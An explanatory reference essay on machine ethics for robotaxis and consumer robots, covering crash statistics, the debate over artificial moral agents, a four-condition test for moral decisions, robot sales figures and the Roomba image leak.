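A car that stops too readily also causes problems. Goodall describes the "flying pass", in which a driver approaches a line of waiting cars at speed and moves into a turn lane at the last moment. This looks just like the start of a rear-end crash to a waiting car's sensors. A car that always responded with evasive action would do so many times a day, which he considers impractical and dangerous. In the extreme case, which roboticists call the "freezing robot problem", a robot that accepts no risk can't move at all.

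### How safe robotaxis are

These failures should be compared with those of human drivers. In *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, Defant (2026) cites official figures of 39,254 traffic deaths in the United States in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million miles driven. Distracted drivers accounted for 3,208 of the deaths. He argues that people judge the technology by each robotaxi mistake but regard human crashes as normal.

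The best evidence on injuries comes from Waymo. Its researchers, Kusano and colleagues, reported in 2025 on 56.7 million miles driven without anyone at the wheel. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. These results apply to one company's cars in the places where it chose to operate, and the researchers had an interest in the outcome.

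Deaths are much harder to measure because they are so rare per mile. Goodall reports a calculation based on US figures for 2009, when human-driven vehicles were involved in a fatal crash about once every 65 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, its probability of covering $m$ million miles without a fatal crash would be $e^{-m/65}$. To be 99% confident that it is safer, we need that probability to fall to 0.01:

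$$m = 65 \ln 100 \approx 300 \text{ million miles}$$

A fleet would have to drive that far, several times the distance in the 2025 study, without a fatal crash. If one occurred, the required distance would be longer.

Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that autonomous vehicles could save tens of thousands of lives a year. About 39,000 people die on US roads each year, so this would mean preventing at least half of those deaths, and therefore replacing most human driving. But Goodall notes that even if every new car sold in the US were fully automated, replacing 90% of the vehicles on the road would take 30 years.

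If the savings are anything like that large, debates about fairness could delay them. Goodall calls this perhaps the strongest argument against research on the ethics of driverless cars, but he replies that a fall in total deaths could still be unfair if car occupants gained while more cyclists died. Kusano and colleagues' figures are reassuring on this point because they show fewer injuries to both cyclists and pedestrians. A company that published only its total crash rate would not answer Goodall's objection.

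## Whether the car's questions extend to every autonomous device

A driverless car raises moral questions because it acts by itself among people, in conditions its makers can only partly predict. A hospital delivery robot does too, and so does a robot mower. If those features are enough, the car is only the best-known case, and every autonomous device faces some version of the same questions. In numbered steps, the argument is:

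1. The device acts without a person deciding at the time.
2. Its actions affect people's interests.
3. Its designers cannot foresee every situation it will meet.
4. Where foresight fails, the device must itself weigh the effects of what it does.
5. So any such device needs some capacity for moral decision.

Most of these steps come from *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006), a short paper that predates robotaxis. Its trolley problem involves a driverless train with five workers on one track ahead and a child on the other.

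Allen and colleagues point out that it is easy to say what makes a single-purpose machine good. A good chess computer wins games, and a good robot vacuum cleaner cleans floors with little supervision. A multipurpose robot is harder to judge. Suppose it is running an errand for its owner when a stranger needs help. Should it help, even if the errand will be late? Should the owner be able to choose this in the robot's settings? If every option it can find might hurt someone, should it hand the decision to a person, and is it still autonomous enough if it does?

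They support the third premise by pointing out that hundreds of people work on the parts of a modern machine, often in different companies, so perhaps nobody fully understands how the whole machine will respond to something new. They conclude that machines will increasingly need "ethical subroutines", a phrase they borrow from *Star Trek*.

The word "any" in the conclusion comes more from the computer scientist Matthias Scheutz. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) quote his claim that "any ordinary decision-making situation from daily life" can become morally charged. Scheutz (2017) calls for moral competence in every cognitive system meant for human social settings in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*.

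The argument could support a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak one is that every autonomous device embodies moral choices that its designers made, knowingly or not. The strong one is that every such device should make moral choices itself, and so should be an artificial moral agent. Premises 1 and 2 are nearly enough for the weak conclusion, but the strong one needs all four.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue against the strong conclusion. They examine six reasons machine ethicists have given for building artificial moral agents, reject them all, and ask for better ones.

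### Kettles and telephones

A device can harm people's interests without injuring their bodies. Allen and colleagues report that when Colin Allen drove from Texas to California, a gas pump would not accept his credit card. The card company's computer had flagged a purchase almost 2,000 miles from home as suspicious, and a person removed the flag when he called. It would be more serious if a medical system denied someone an operation. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that if hackers or another company get the data a home robot collects, the people in the home may lose a mortgage or face blackmail.

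They then use this breadth to argue against Scheutz. If a machine needs moral reasoning whenever it could harm someone, and leaking data is a harm, then phones, fridges, alarm clocks and kettles need it too, a conclusion they consider untenable.

But the kettle is a poor counterexample to the numbered argument because it doesn't satisfy premise 1. Someone switches it on and decides when to pour. Industrial robots are a better counterexample, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins also use. Many of these robots act on their own to some degree, and some have killed people, but factories have dealt with the danger with fences and sensors, and nobody thinks the robots should deliberate.

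So the first two premises don't lead to the strong conclusion. They do support the weak one, because somebody decided how fast the arm may swing and how close a person may come before it stops. Somebody made decisions like these for a kettle too, such as including a switch that cuts the power when it boils dry. But a kettle's user can make up for a bad design by being careful. An autonomous device may have no user at hand when it meets someone, and then the designer's decision is final. The weak conclusion therefore matters more as devices become more autonomous.

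*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies from eight contributors. Ben Byford thinks the regress is less absurd than it looks, since connected appliances usually share a hub and moral software could run there. This might make the software cheap, but it's hard to see why a kettle would need it. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan concede that household appliances need not be moral agents, since a toaster that could burn someone only has to work safely and reliably. They reject both the claim that every potentially harmful machine should be a moral agent and the claim that none should.

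### Being in a situation and having a role

A machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role, that is, the task of weighing people's interests. This distinction is probably the most useful part of van Wynsberghe and Robbins' paper. A therapy dog in a home for the elderly works among frail people whom it could knock over. Its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls, deals with matters of life and death. It correlates a caller's breathing and speech with the risk of a heart attack and shows the result to the operator, who decides what to do.

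The distinction creates a dilemma for anyone who thinks artificial moral agents are inevitable. Machines in hospitals and armies will have moral roles only if people give them those roles, and people can decline to. Without such roles, the machines don't need moral reasoning any more than a microwave in a hospital kitchen does.

Corti isn't a test of premise 1, however. Fabio Fossa, another of the eight contributors, objects that the program isn't autonomous, because it only supports a task that people still carry out. A fair comparison would be an emergency line with no human operators. Fossa proposes that if a task requires moral judgment from a person, automating it completely gives the machine a moral role, whether or not anyone intended that. He thinks driving is such a task. Designers could make the machine freeze whenever a moral question came up, but it would then no longer work autonomously,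 and fewer people would want it.

Fossa's test is better than a list of sensitive places such as hospitals, but it may be too broad. A gardener mowing a lawn will stop if a neighbor collapses on the other side of the fence. If he carried on, he would seem to be failing as a person rather than as a gardener, which suggests that mowing itself doesn't require moral judgment. A robot mowing the lawn would have only what its designers included, without the conscience that people bring to any job. The stranger in Allen and colleagues' example is in the same position as the neighbor, because rescuing people was never part of the errand.

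Replacing the gardener with a robot leaves one fewer person around to notice the neighbor. That is a real loss, but the remedy could be simple, such as an alarm the neighbor can trigger. The loss doesn't mean that the mower should be programmed to weigh people's lives against mowing the lawn.

Even a task with an obvious moral side may not require the machine to do any moral reasoning. Alejandro Rosas thinks Corti could send ambulances by itself once it was as good as a person at judging the facts. It would need only a rule that connects those facts to an action. A simple version is easy to write down. Let $p$ be the probability that the caller is having a heart attack, $M$ the harm of missing one, and $F$ the harm of sending an ambulance for nothing, since somebody else may need it. Sending one does less expected harm than not sending one when

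$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

If missing a heart attack is 19 times as bad as a wasted trip, the program should send an ambulance whenever the probability is above 5%. If it is only 4 times as bad, the threshold is 20%. Somebody has to choose that ratio, weighing this caller's life against the lives of others who might need the ambulance. The program only compares the probability with the threshold. It has a moral choice built into it but doesn't make one, so it fits the weak conclusion and is a counterexample to the strong one.

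The threshold can also become wrong. On a night when only one ambulance is free, a wasted trip does more harm than usual. Designers who think of this can make the threshold depend on the number of free ambulances, but they can't adjust it for circumstances they didn't foresee, which is the problem premise 3 describes.

### Unforeseen situations

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would deal with unforeseen situations by restricting where the machine works. AlphaGo's designers can't predict its next move, but its moves don't hurt anyone. The example shows a gap in the argument. Premise 2 is about actions that affect people and premise 3 is about situations that nobody foresaw, but the conclusion depends on situations that are unforeseen and also affect people. A robot vacuum cleaner constantly meets new arrangements of furniture, but hardly any of them affect anyone's interests.

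Scott Robbins later developed the idea of restriction under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher envelops its task in a box, which avoids the risk that a humanoid robot washing dishes at the sink might hit someone. Driverless cars would similarly operate in zones with signs they can read in any weather and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan reply that people outside the zones would still depend on human drivers, who may be more dangerous. Even inside a zone, a car could break down in front of another or an animal could get through the barrier.

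This reply is convincing for cars, which are useful largely because they can go where people are. It is weaker for a device that loses little by staying inside a fence or doing one narrow job. Erica Neely expects restriction to fail in the long run, because people will build general-purpose machines that move between many kinds of situations. Having a person step in every time would defeat the purpose of such machines. Rosas agrees that these machines would need their own moral reasoning, but thinks narrower ones can do without it. On this view, the argument is mostly about future devices.

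Premise 4 is open to doubt even when an unforeseen situation does affect people, because the device could stop or call someone. Stopping works if the device can detect that it can't handle the situation, and if standing still does no harm. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street failed the first condition, and a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance fails the second. Calling someone works if there is time. A car about to crash has no time, which is the main reason cars are Formosa and Ryan's favorite example. Allen and colleagues themselves write that people should intervene more in what machines decide if artificial moral agents turn out to have clear limits.

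Premise 3 also counts against the proposed remedy, because designers write the moral software too and can't foresee every situation it will have to handle. Allen and colleagues concede that a robot with a set of moral constraints would have only a "bounded morality", behaving inoffensively as long as each situation fitted the constraints its designers had predicted. Machine ethicists have also argued that robots need moral reasoning because they are unpredictable, and that this reasoning would lead the public to trust them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins consider it inconsistent to expect both unpredictability and trust.

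Susan and Michael Anderson, who have built several small ethical programs, answer that general principles extend to new cases. Their programs learn a principle from examples that ethicists agree on, and the principle then governs everything the machine does. They say their programs have behaved well in situations they had not anticipated.

This seems plausible when the new situation combines familiar features in a new way. A pill robot that weighs a missed dose against the patient's wishes can probably do so for amounts of harm that its designers never considered. But if its record of doses is wrong, the robot will reach the wrong answer however well it applies its principle about missed pills. Moral reasoning can help a device handle more situations well, but only where the device can detect what matters in them.

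Alan Winfield, a roboticist who has built experimental ethical robots, doesn't accept that complexity is a special reason to build artificial moral agents. He writes that all robots are more or less unpredictable in the real world because the world itself is unpredictable. If moral machines ever became practical, he would want them to pass tougher tests than other robots.

### Safety and morality

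People already have ways to make dangerous machines acceptable. An elevator door has a sensor that keeps it from closing on anyone, a lawn mower has a guard around its blades, and people keep chainsaws out of daycare centers. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that if the purpose of artificial moral agents is to prevent harm, then the real subject is safety. They prefer the term "safe robots" because they think the word "moral" can mislead people into believing that a robot cares about them.

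Allen and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They write that trusting a multipurpose machine takes "something more than traditional product safety", because the machine has to respond flexibly in places where its designers and owners aren't present. Formosa and Ryan list three kinds of case in which safety isn't enough:

- The machine could prevent harm that it isn't causing, as when someone falls into a river beside it.
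- One person's safety conflicts with another's, as when a robotic triage nurse has too little medicine for everyone.
- Safety conflicts with something else of value, as when a patient refuses her medication.

Fossa gives a clear example of the third kind. A robot feeds a patient whose illness has left her very weak but hasn't affected her judgment. She decides to stop eating and let herself die, but the robot continues to feed her as gently as before. It doesn't physically injure her and would pass any safety test, but many people would say that it wrongs her. The Andersons make a similar point with an example in which harm is the right choice. A robot that looks after a young child might push him over to stop him from running in front of a speeding car.

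Van Wynsberghe and Robbins can't easily dismiss such cases, because they insist that ethics is more than safety. Fossa points out that "safe robot" is therefore the wrong name for a machine that also respects a person's refusal.

But these cases prove only that a designer has to think about more than safety. They would prove that the device has to as well only if no rule written in advance could settle the matter. The feeding robot needs a rule to stop when the patient clearly refuses, and perhaps to call a nurse. This rule protects her autonomy, and a designer can write it without making the robot able to weigh autonomy against health. A triage robot could similarly follow a protocol that a hospital had agreed on.

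Moral reasoning may also be unwelcome if the device uses it to overrule its owner. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine a woman who has been drinking at home with her partner. He becomes violent and she runs to her car, but its breathalyzer detects the alcohol and the engine won't start. In a milder example, an old person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that anyone knows which response would make the robot good.

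Formosa and Ryan think the robot should usually bring the wine, as a relative would, because people are entitled to make unhealthy choices. They also point out that the car in the first example is a simple machine with a fixed rule, and that a car able to take the woman's danger into account might do better. It might, but it would need a way to detect that she was in danger. If it relied on her word, any drunk driver could make the same claim. A fixed rule will sometimes be terribly wrong, but it is hard to get around by lying.

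### Whether a machine can judge at all

Some philosophers object to the idea of a machine that makes moral decisions. In a piece for AI4Europe (2021), Vincent Müller gives the rule "if H = 1 and M = 0, set B = 1." In a driverless car, this might mean that if there is a human on the road who isn't moving, the car should brake. In a toaster, it might mean that if someone has pressed the button and the heat is below the maximum, the heating should come on. The car's rule seems to state an obligation when it is put into words, but the mechanism is the same in both machines. It makes no difference to a toaster whether the toast is burnt or crisp. Müller concludes that machines have no obligations and that nobody can sensibly praise or blame them.

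He seems right about obligation, but a machine doesn't need obligations to act rightly or wrongly. Allen and colleagues require only that it act as if it were a moral agent. They describe a "Moral Turing Test", in which a judge reads paired descriptions of what a person and a machine did. If the judge picks out the machine more often than chance, the machine fails. They admit that behaving like a human may be too low a standard.

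Müller considers it a fallacy to conclude that a machine is like us because it behaves like us, so we would learn nothing about obligation from a machine's passing such a test. A buyer would still learn something about how the machine behaves. Müller's own view, which is very close to the weak conclusion, is that a good machine is one that contributes to human purposes, and ultimately to happiness, and that its makers are responsible if it doesn't.

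Carissa Véliz bases a similar view on sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, she holds that a moral agent must be autonomous and morally responsible, and that algorithms can be neither because they feel nothing. When Google's VisionAI produced racist results, people blamed those who had designed and deployed it. If Véliz is right, we shouldn't blame the device when something goes wrong. Her argument would undermine premise 4 only if a machine also needed feelings to choose well. The Andersons deny that it does, arguing that emotions often lead people to act badly, though they accept that a robot must recognize the feelings of the people around it.

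Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, argues that attempts to build ethics into machines rest on a flawed understanding of ethics. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he holds that a moral dilemma is a problem for the particular person who faces it, and that the force of moral advice depends partly on the life of the person who gives it. A daughter deciding whether to move her father into a nursing home can't just look up the answer, and she might reasonably ignore advice from someone who had never cared for anybody. This is a good reason to be wary of machines that give moral advice. It has much less bearing on how much room a robotaxi should leave when passing a cyclist, because the answer doesn't depend on whose car it is.

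The objection most relevant to premise 4 concerns moral sensitivity, the skill of noticing which features of a situation matter and how. Joris Graff argues that nobody can write this skill down as rules, so machines that follow fixed rules will be too rigid. Machines that learn from examples may generalize wrongly, because they don't share the human life that lets us understand those examples. He still thinks artificial moral agents might be feasible in restricted areas.

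Graff's objection is about how well the machine chooses, so asking it only to act as if it were a moral agent doesn't avoid the problem. Under premise 4, the device does the weighing in exactly the situations its designers didn't foresee, where a lack of moral sensitivity would do the most damage. How much sensitivity a machine lacks is partly an empirical question, and the answer may change as machines learn from more human writing. But until someone has tested a device in surprising situations, premise 4 gives no reason to expect the device to do better than a cautious rule.

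Even a machine that judged well could have a bad effect on its users. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recall Aristotle's view that people acquire moral understanding through practice, and worry that people will lose it if machines make moral decisions for them. Formosa and Ryan agree that this is a reason to limit how much moral decision-making people hand over, but think it would be perverse to keep making worse decisions just for the practice. This seems right for a car in an emergency, since drivers get little moral practice from the half second before a crash.

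### Embodying moral choices and making them

The objections don't refute the weak conclusion. Müller's view depends on it, since makers can be responsible for a machine's conduct only if they had some choice about that conduct. The strong conclusion doesn't hold for every autonomous device, because the welding arm and the automatic ambulance line don't need moral reasoning. Other devices may need it, and the remaining disagreement is about which ones.

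Formosa and Ryan set two conditions. The device must face at least one of their three kinds of case, and handing the judgment to a person must be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. Dennis and Slavkovik (2018) put more weight on testing. They think it is clearly better to build implicit ethical agents, which don't represent moral considerations, because designers can then evaluate the moral choices before anyone uses the machine. They would use explicit moral reasoning only when the setting is too unpredictable or complex for that.

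Even the driverless car is a doubtful case by these standards. Rosas thinks cars should resolve trolley-style dilemmas as the law requires, and that implicit agents could do this, since a car would only have to work out the facts. Formosa and Ryan disagree, and describe a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves toward the smaller number because this is supposed to maximize happiness. Such a car would represent a moral consideration and act on it, and they think engineers could probably build a crude one now.

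The risk-weighing planner that Geisslinger and colleagues tested suggests why the two sides find it hard to agree. It compares paths by their risk to each person, which looks like weighing people's interests, but the engineers had already chosen the formula and the weights. This kind of moral choice involves choosing a principle and applying it to a case, and people can do the first while a machine does the second. A defensible version of the strong conclusion would require devices only to apply principles, and only when their cases are too sudden or too varied for people to settle one by one.

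The dispute is also partly about what counts as an artificial moral agent. In *Artificial Moral Agents*, Reiter, Norman and colleagues quote a definition that covers any machine capable of "at least [...] avoiding immoral behavior". This would include cash machines, which hardly anyone objects to. Their review of ten papers published between 2017 and 2024 found one that openly favored developing artificial moral agents, two that opposed it and seven that took neither side. A single reviewer selected the papers by following citations, so the sample doesn't reliably represent the field, but it suggests that firm positions are rarer than they might seem from the exchange between van Wynsberghe and Robbins and their critics.

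Van Wynsberghe and Robbins propose a moratorium on selling robots marketed as having ethical reasoning skills, while academic research continues. Winfield called this premature in 2019 because the only explicit ethical agents at the time were a few laboratory prototypes. A more lasting problem is that the moratorium depends on what the seller claims. A company whose car divides risk between a cyclist and a passenger could avoid the moratorium by describing the software as a safety feature.

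## Why limited autonomy has postponed the questions for most consumer robots

Robot vacuum cleaners also act on their own among people, and there are far more of them than robotaxis, but hardly anyone asks whose interests a vacuum cleaner should put first. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) suggests a reason. People have used machines with some autonomy for about fifty years, including factory robots, automated trains and household appliances. Those machines either worked apart from people or couldn't do any damage, whereas driverless vehicles travel among people and can do damage.

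A robot vacuum cleaner shares the floor with everyone in the house, so only the claim about damage can apply to it. That claim is slightly too strong, since a vacuum cleaner can knock over a vase or trip someone. The vacuum cleaner's limits explain why it raises fewer moral questions than a car, but not all of those limits are limits on its autonomy.

### Four conditions for a moral decision

A short test makes the explanation easier to check. It is this reference's own synthesis of points from the debate about artificial moral agents, not an established test. A device makes a moral decision in operation only if:

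1. It has more than one option.
2. The options affect someone's interests differently.
3. It can detect whatever makes them different.
4. No person decides in time.

Interests include property and privacy as well as physical safety. The device has to detect the difference between its options, but it doesn't have to understand that difference. The people in the last condition are those dealing with the device at the time, such as its owner or a remote operator. A designer who wrote a general rule years earlier doesn't count, because otherwise no device would meet the condition.

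A device can pass the test without weighing anyone's interests itself. The automatic ambulance line, for example, would meet all four conditions even though people chose its threshold. The test only identifies the devices for which it makes sense to ask how they should choose.

The table compares a basic robot vacuum cleaner that touches something in a hallway with a robotaxi that is about to pass a cyclist. The vacuum has a bumper and no camera.

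| Condition | Vacuum cleaner | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| More than one option | Yes: it can turn left, turn right or back away | Yes: it can pass close, pass further out or stay behind |
| Options affect someone differently | Rarely: the obstacle is usually furniture | Yes: they divide the risk between cyclist and passenger |
| Device can detect the difference | No: the bumper switch gives the same signal for a foot as for a chair leg | Yes: its sensors distinguish cyclists from parked cars |
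| No person decides in time | Often: the owner may be out | Yes: there is no driver |

Occasionally the obstacle in the hallway is the foot of an old woman with a walking frame, who could lose her balance if the robot keeps nudging her. She can't bend down to switch it off, and nobody else is home. What the robot does next matters a lot to her, but it still makes no moral decision, because its sensors can't distinguish her from a chair.

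A device that fails the test can still do serious harm. Robotaxis usually pass, but the Cruise car that dragged a woman in San Francisco failed at that moment because it hadn't detected her. The decision to examine in that case is the engineers' choice to have cars pull over after a side collision.

### Five limits on consumer robots

A robot built for a narrow task has few options. *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics* (Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues, 2025) cites a standard definition of a robot's autonomy as the ability to perform its intended tasks using its sensors and without human intervention. By this definition, a robot vacuum cleaner can be very autonomous even if it can do almost nothing besides clean. If its owner collapses in the kitchen, it can clean around him or stop. It can't bring him a phone, so nobody has to decide whether it should interrupt its cleaning to fetch one.

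Most robots perceive too little to meet the condition about detecting the difference. Software that ranks moral principles doesn't help with this. Charisi and colleagues describe a program by Dennis and others that uses a ranking of principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" to pick the action that violates them least. The program relies on another system to identify which actions would violate which principle. A vacuum cleaner could easily store such a ranking, but its bumper could never detect that the next push would hurt someone.

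Little force keeps most collisions trivial. A moving object's kinetic energy is a rough guide to how much damage it can do:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2} m v^2$$

Assume that a vacuum cleaner weighs 3.5 kg and moves at 0.3 m/s, and that a car weighs 1,800 kg and drives at 13.4 m/s, or 30 mph. Then

$$E_{\text{vacuum}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3.5 \times 0.3^2 \approx 0.16 \text{ joules}$$

$$E_{\text{car}} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1800 \times 13.4^2 \approx 160{,}000 \text{ joules}$$

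The car has about a million times as much kinetic energy as the vacuum cleaner. It has about 500 times the mass, and its greater speed multiplies the energy by about another 2,000, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. The vacuum cleaner would gain as much energy as it has by falling about 5 mm, and the car would by falling about 9 m.

This comparison covers only harm from the robot's own movement. If a 70 kg woman trips over the vacuum cleaner and her center of gravity drops 0.9 m, her fall releases about 620 joules, almost 4,000 times the robot's kinetic energy. A robot mower also travels slowly, but its spinning blades can injure people and animals. A robot with a camera can also wrong people without touching them.

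A device that can always stop without hurting anyone never faces an unavoidable-harm dilemma. A vacuum cleaner that gets stuck under the sofa leaves some dust on the floor, whereas a stopped robotaxi may block an ambulance. But a stopped vacuum cleaner can still be a hazard. Araiza-Illan and colleagues point out that a robot still affects the space around it after someone has turned it off, and a vacuum cleaner that runs out of power in a dark hallway is easy to trip over. Designers can reduce this danger by making it return to its dock while it still has some charge.

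The owner also decides when and where the robot runs. She may run it at ten in the morning, when the children are at school, and close the door to the room where her father is sleeping. In doing so, she makes most of the choices about who has to put up with it. The children may still come home early, but the schedule leaves fewer situations in which the robot's choices affect anyone.

The narrow task and the owner's schedule limit a robot's autonomy in the engineering sense. Low force is a different kind of limit. If a robot vacuum kept the same bumper and software but weighed as much as a car and drove at 30 mph, it would be no more autonomous, but nobody would let it into a house. Limited autonomy is therefore only part of the explanation. These robots are also light and slow, and their work can wait.

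The limits can also disappear one at a time. A robot may gain a camera while staying light and slow, or gain a blade while perceiving no more than before. To judge whether a new product raises moral questions, it is probably better to ask which limits it lacks than how autonomous it is overall.

### How many robots these limits cover

Consumer robots far outsell other service robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts 2025 sales at almost 34.2 million consumer robots, up 37%, and almost 250,000 robots for professional use. The latest breakdown of consumer robots by type is for 2024. The federation's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) puts sales that year at close to 20.1 million, 97% of them robots for domestic tasks. The other two classes are social interaction and education, and care at home.

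| Type | Units sold in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Domestic tasks | about 19.5 million |
| Social interaction and education | roughly 0.6 million |
| Care at home | 536 |

The figures for the first two types are approximate because they are calculated from the 97% share. Only about one robot in 37,500 is for care at home. The federation says this is because such robots have to cope with less structured environments and do work more centered on people, which requires greater safety and reliability. This fits the four conditions well, because a care robot has more options than a vacuum cleaner and its choices affect people more.

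The 2025 figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation doesn't scale them up to the whole industry. It also strongly discourages comparisons between editions of its report, because the sample changes every year. For example, if sales rose by 37% to 34.2 million, the earlier figure must have been about 25 million, but the previous edition gave 20.1 million.

"Domestic tasks" covers machines that differ a lot in how much damage they can do. The market research firm IDC gives a finer breakdown in *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026), which counts mowers, pool cleaners and window cleaners as cleaning robots. IDC puts total shipments in 2025 at 32.72 million, nearly three-quarters of them vacuum cleaners. Manufacturers also shipped 2.75 million cleaners for in-ground pools and 1.32 million mowers that work without a boundary wire. Those mowers made up 66.2% of their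 category, which implies about 2 million mowers in all.

Limited autonomy has therefore postponed the moral questions for most consumer robots, if we count by units. Nearly three in four of these machines are vacuum cleaners. About 6% are mowers, to which the limit on force doesn't apply, but this share is growing. Mower shipments rose by 63.8% in 2025, compared with 20.1% for all cleaning robots.

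The growth is entirely in mowers without a boundary wire, whose shipments nearly tripled while those of the older type fell by about a tenth. A boundary wire is a simple way for an owner to decide where a mower may go. The newer models find their position by satellite, camera or laser, so the boundary is a line on a map and the mower has to work out which side it is on. The owner still sets the boundary, but keeping the mower within it now depends on the machine's perception.

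Sales figures don't measure how much moral difficulty a robot causes. A few hundred care robots may well raise more hard questions than millions of vacuum cleaners. Humanoid robots get a lot of attention, but the federation counts only about 7,000 full-size ones sold in 2025, all meant for commercial or professional use. It also notes that humanoids often need teleoperation, in which case a person still makes many of the decisions.

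### Choices made before the robot reaches the home

Critics could fairly object that the test leaves out designers. If designers decide in advance how a robot behaves, they have already answered the moral questions, out of sight and before anyone bought the robot, so the questions were not postponed.

Araiza-Illan and colleagues, whose roadmap came out of a 2023 seminar of roboticists, philosophers and others, hold that responsible robotics is about human responsibility, including responsibility for ethically sensitive design decisions. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) points out that the designer of a rule-based system has to decide beforehand which rules to include. It also found that attempts to program ethics into machines were concentrated in very few domains. Designers in other domains made similar choices but probably didn't think of them as ethics.

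Even picking the spring for a robot vacuum's bumper involves such a choice, because it trades a cleaner floor against some discomfort to whoever gets in the way. If the bumper switch closes at the lightest touch, the robot turns away from curtains and leaves dust behind them. A switch that takes a firm push lets the robot clean there, but the robot also presses harder against toes and cats.

A much more serious example involves iRobot's Roomba. *Screenshots from Roomba video recording of a woman on the toilet* (Guo, 2022) reported that in the fall of 2020, gig workers in Venezuela posted to online forums pictures that test versions of the Roomba had taken inside people's homes. iRobot had sent the pictures to Scale AI, a San Francisco company that pays workers abroad to label the objects in images so that software can learn to recognize them. The workers shared at least 15 images, including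 one of a woman on the toilet and one of a child, in groups where they talked about their jobs. Scale AI had received over two million images from iRobot, according to HotHardware's *Sucks robot vac records you on toilet Facebook sees it*.

iRobot replied that the pictures came from special development robots with modified hardware and software, not from robots it sold to customers. The people in whose homes the robots worked were employees and paid data collectors who had signed consent agreements. The agreements encouraged them to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the robot's way. iRobot's chief executive, Colin Angle, defended collecting such images as necessary for training the robots to recognize objects. The company ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the journalists asked about the pictures.

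The reply answers the fear that any Roomba on sale might do the same. iRobot also had a good reputation for privacy. The Mozilla Foundation's *iRobot Roombas* notes that an independent security firm tested a consumer model in 2022 and found no issues.

The testers' consent is open to question. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that nearly a dozen testers told the magazine they felt misled. Half a dozen of them shared similar versions of a test agreement of about 1,300 words. It allowed iRobot to use their images for machine learning and object detection, but never explicitly mentioned that other people would look at them. An iRobot spokesman said that tests which capture images for labeling have specific terms. One tester, who works in IT, had understood the terms and thought iRobot disclosed the data collection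 responsibly, but he still objected that a contractor had been able to export the pictures.

The tester also can't consent for everyone else in the house. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a privacy organization, told MIT Technology Review that the agreement left one person to consent for the whole household. A child can't sign such a contract, and it isn't realistic to keep a child away from a robot that roams the whole house several times a week.

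People, not the robot, made the moral decisions in this case. The robot recorded whatever was in front of it and could not treat a bathroom with a woman in it differently from an empty one. Someone at iRobot chose to send the images to outside workers, who could see people's faces in them, and some of those workers chose to post them.

Even a robot with limited autonomy raises moral questions. Designers answer some of them in advance, such as who sees the robot's pictures or how stiff its bumper should be, often without telling the people affected. Limited autonomy has postponed only the question of what a device should do when people's interests conflict in a way its designers never imagined. Designers can't settle that in advance, but such conflicts are rare with a device as limited as a vacuum cleaner.

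### Cameras and object recognition

iRobot wanted the pictures in order to give its robots better perception, which is what a basic vacuum cleaner lacks. If this effort has succeeded, recent models may already be able to detect the difference between options that affect people differently.

There is little evidence about what the newest models can detect. Security Intelligence's *Why robot vacuums have cameras* reports that earlier Roombas could recognize about 80 household objects. IDC's account of the 2025 market says that AI is changing obstacle avoidance through "scene understanding", and that people can control robots in ordinary language. But IDC was advising the industry on what sells, and it reports no tests of how well the robots understand a scene.

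A robot can sometimes meet all four conditions just by recognizing objects. Suppose a vacuum cleaner's camera detects a sleeping cat while the owner is out, and the robot steers well clear of it. The robot could have gone closer, the cat would have minded, the software detected the cat, and nobody else was there to decide. The robot only matched a shape to a label and followed a rule about cats, but the robotaxi in the table passed on similar grounds, so the vacuum cleaner should pass too.

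In other cases a label is much less informative. "Person" is the right label for a man lying on the living room floor whether he is stretching or has had a stroke, but the robot should clean around him quietly in the first case and make as much noise as possible in the second.

An experiment that Nallur describes gives some idea of what else a robot would need. Vanderelst and Winfield programmed a small humanoid robot with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws, which put avoiding harm to people first, obeying orders second and the robot's own survival third. They added a program called a "consequence engine", which used a model of the robot and its surroundings to predict the outcome of the robot's current plan every few seconds. The program gave a penalty to any outcome that broke a law, with the largest for harm to a person, and it could interrupt the plan and set a new goal.

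This robot had to detect a person and predict what was about to happen to them, because the penalties depended on that outcome. It worked in situations the researchers had set up, but Nallur considers the method extremely fragile, since a typing error in the penalties could reverse the robot's priorities. A vacuum cleaner that recognizes people has one of the inputs for such a prediction, but nothing in IDC's account suggests that home robots on sale make the prediction.

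Recent models therefore probably meet the detection condition for some of the objects they can recognize, and fail it when the difference lies in what is happening to someone. This changes little for most of what they do, because a robot that can tell a cat from a shoe would still hit either one with only 0.16 joules of energy, and can still stop without hurting anyone.

Those limits don't protect people's privacy when a robot has a camera. Suppose a robot vacuum detects a person in the bathroom it is cleaning. It can keep recording, turn away or delete the image, and these options affect the person's privacy very differently. The image may also leave the house before anyone else can decide what to do. The robot then meets all four conditions, although it is as light and slow as any other vacuum cleaner.

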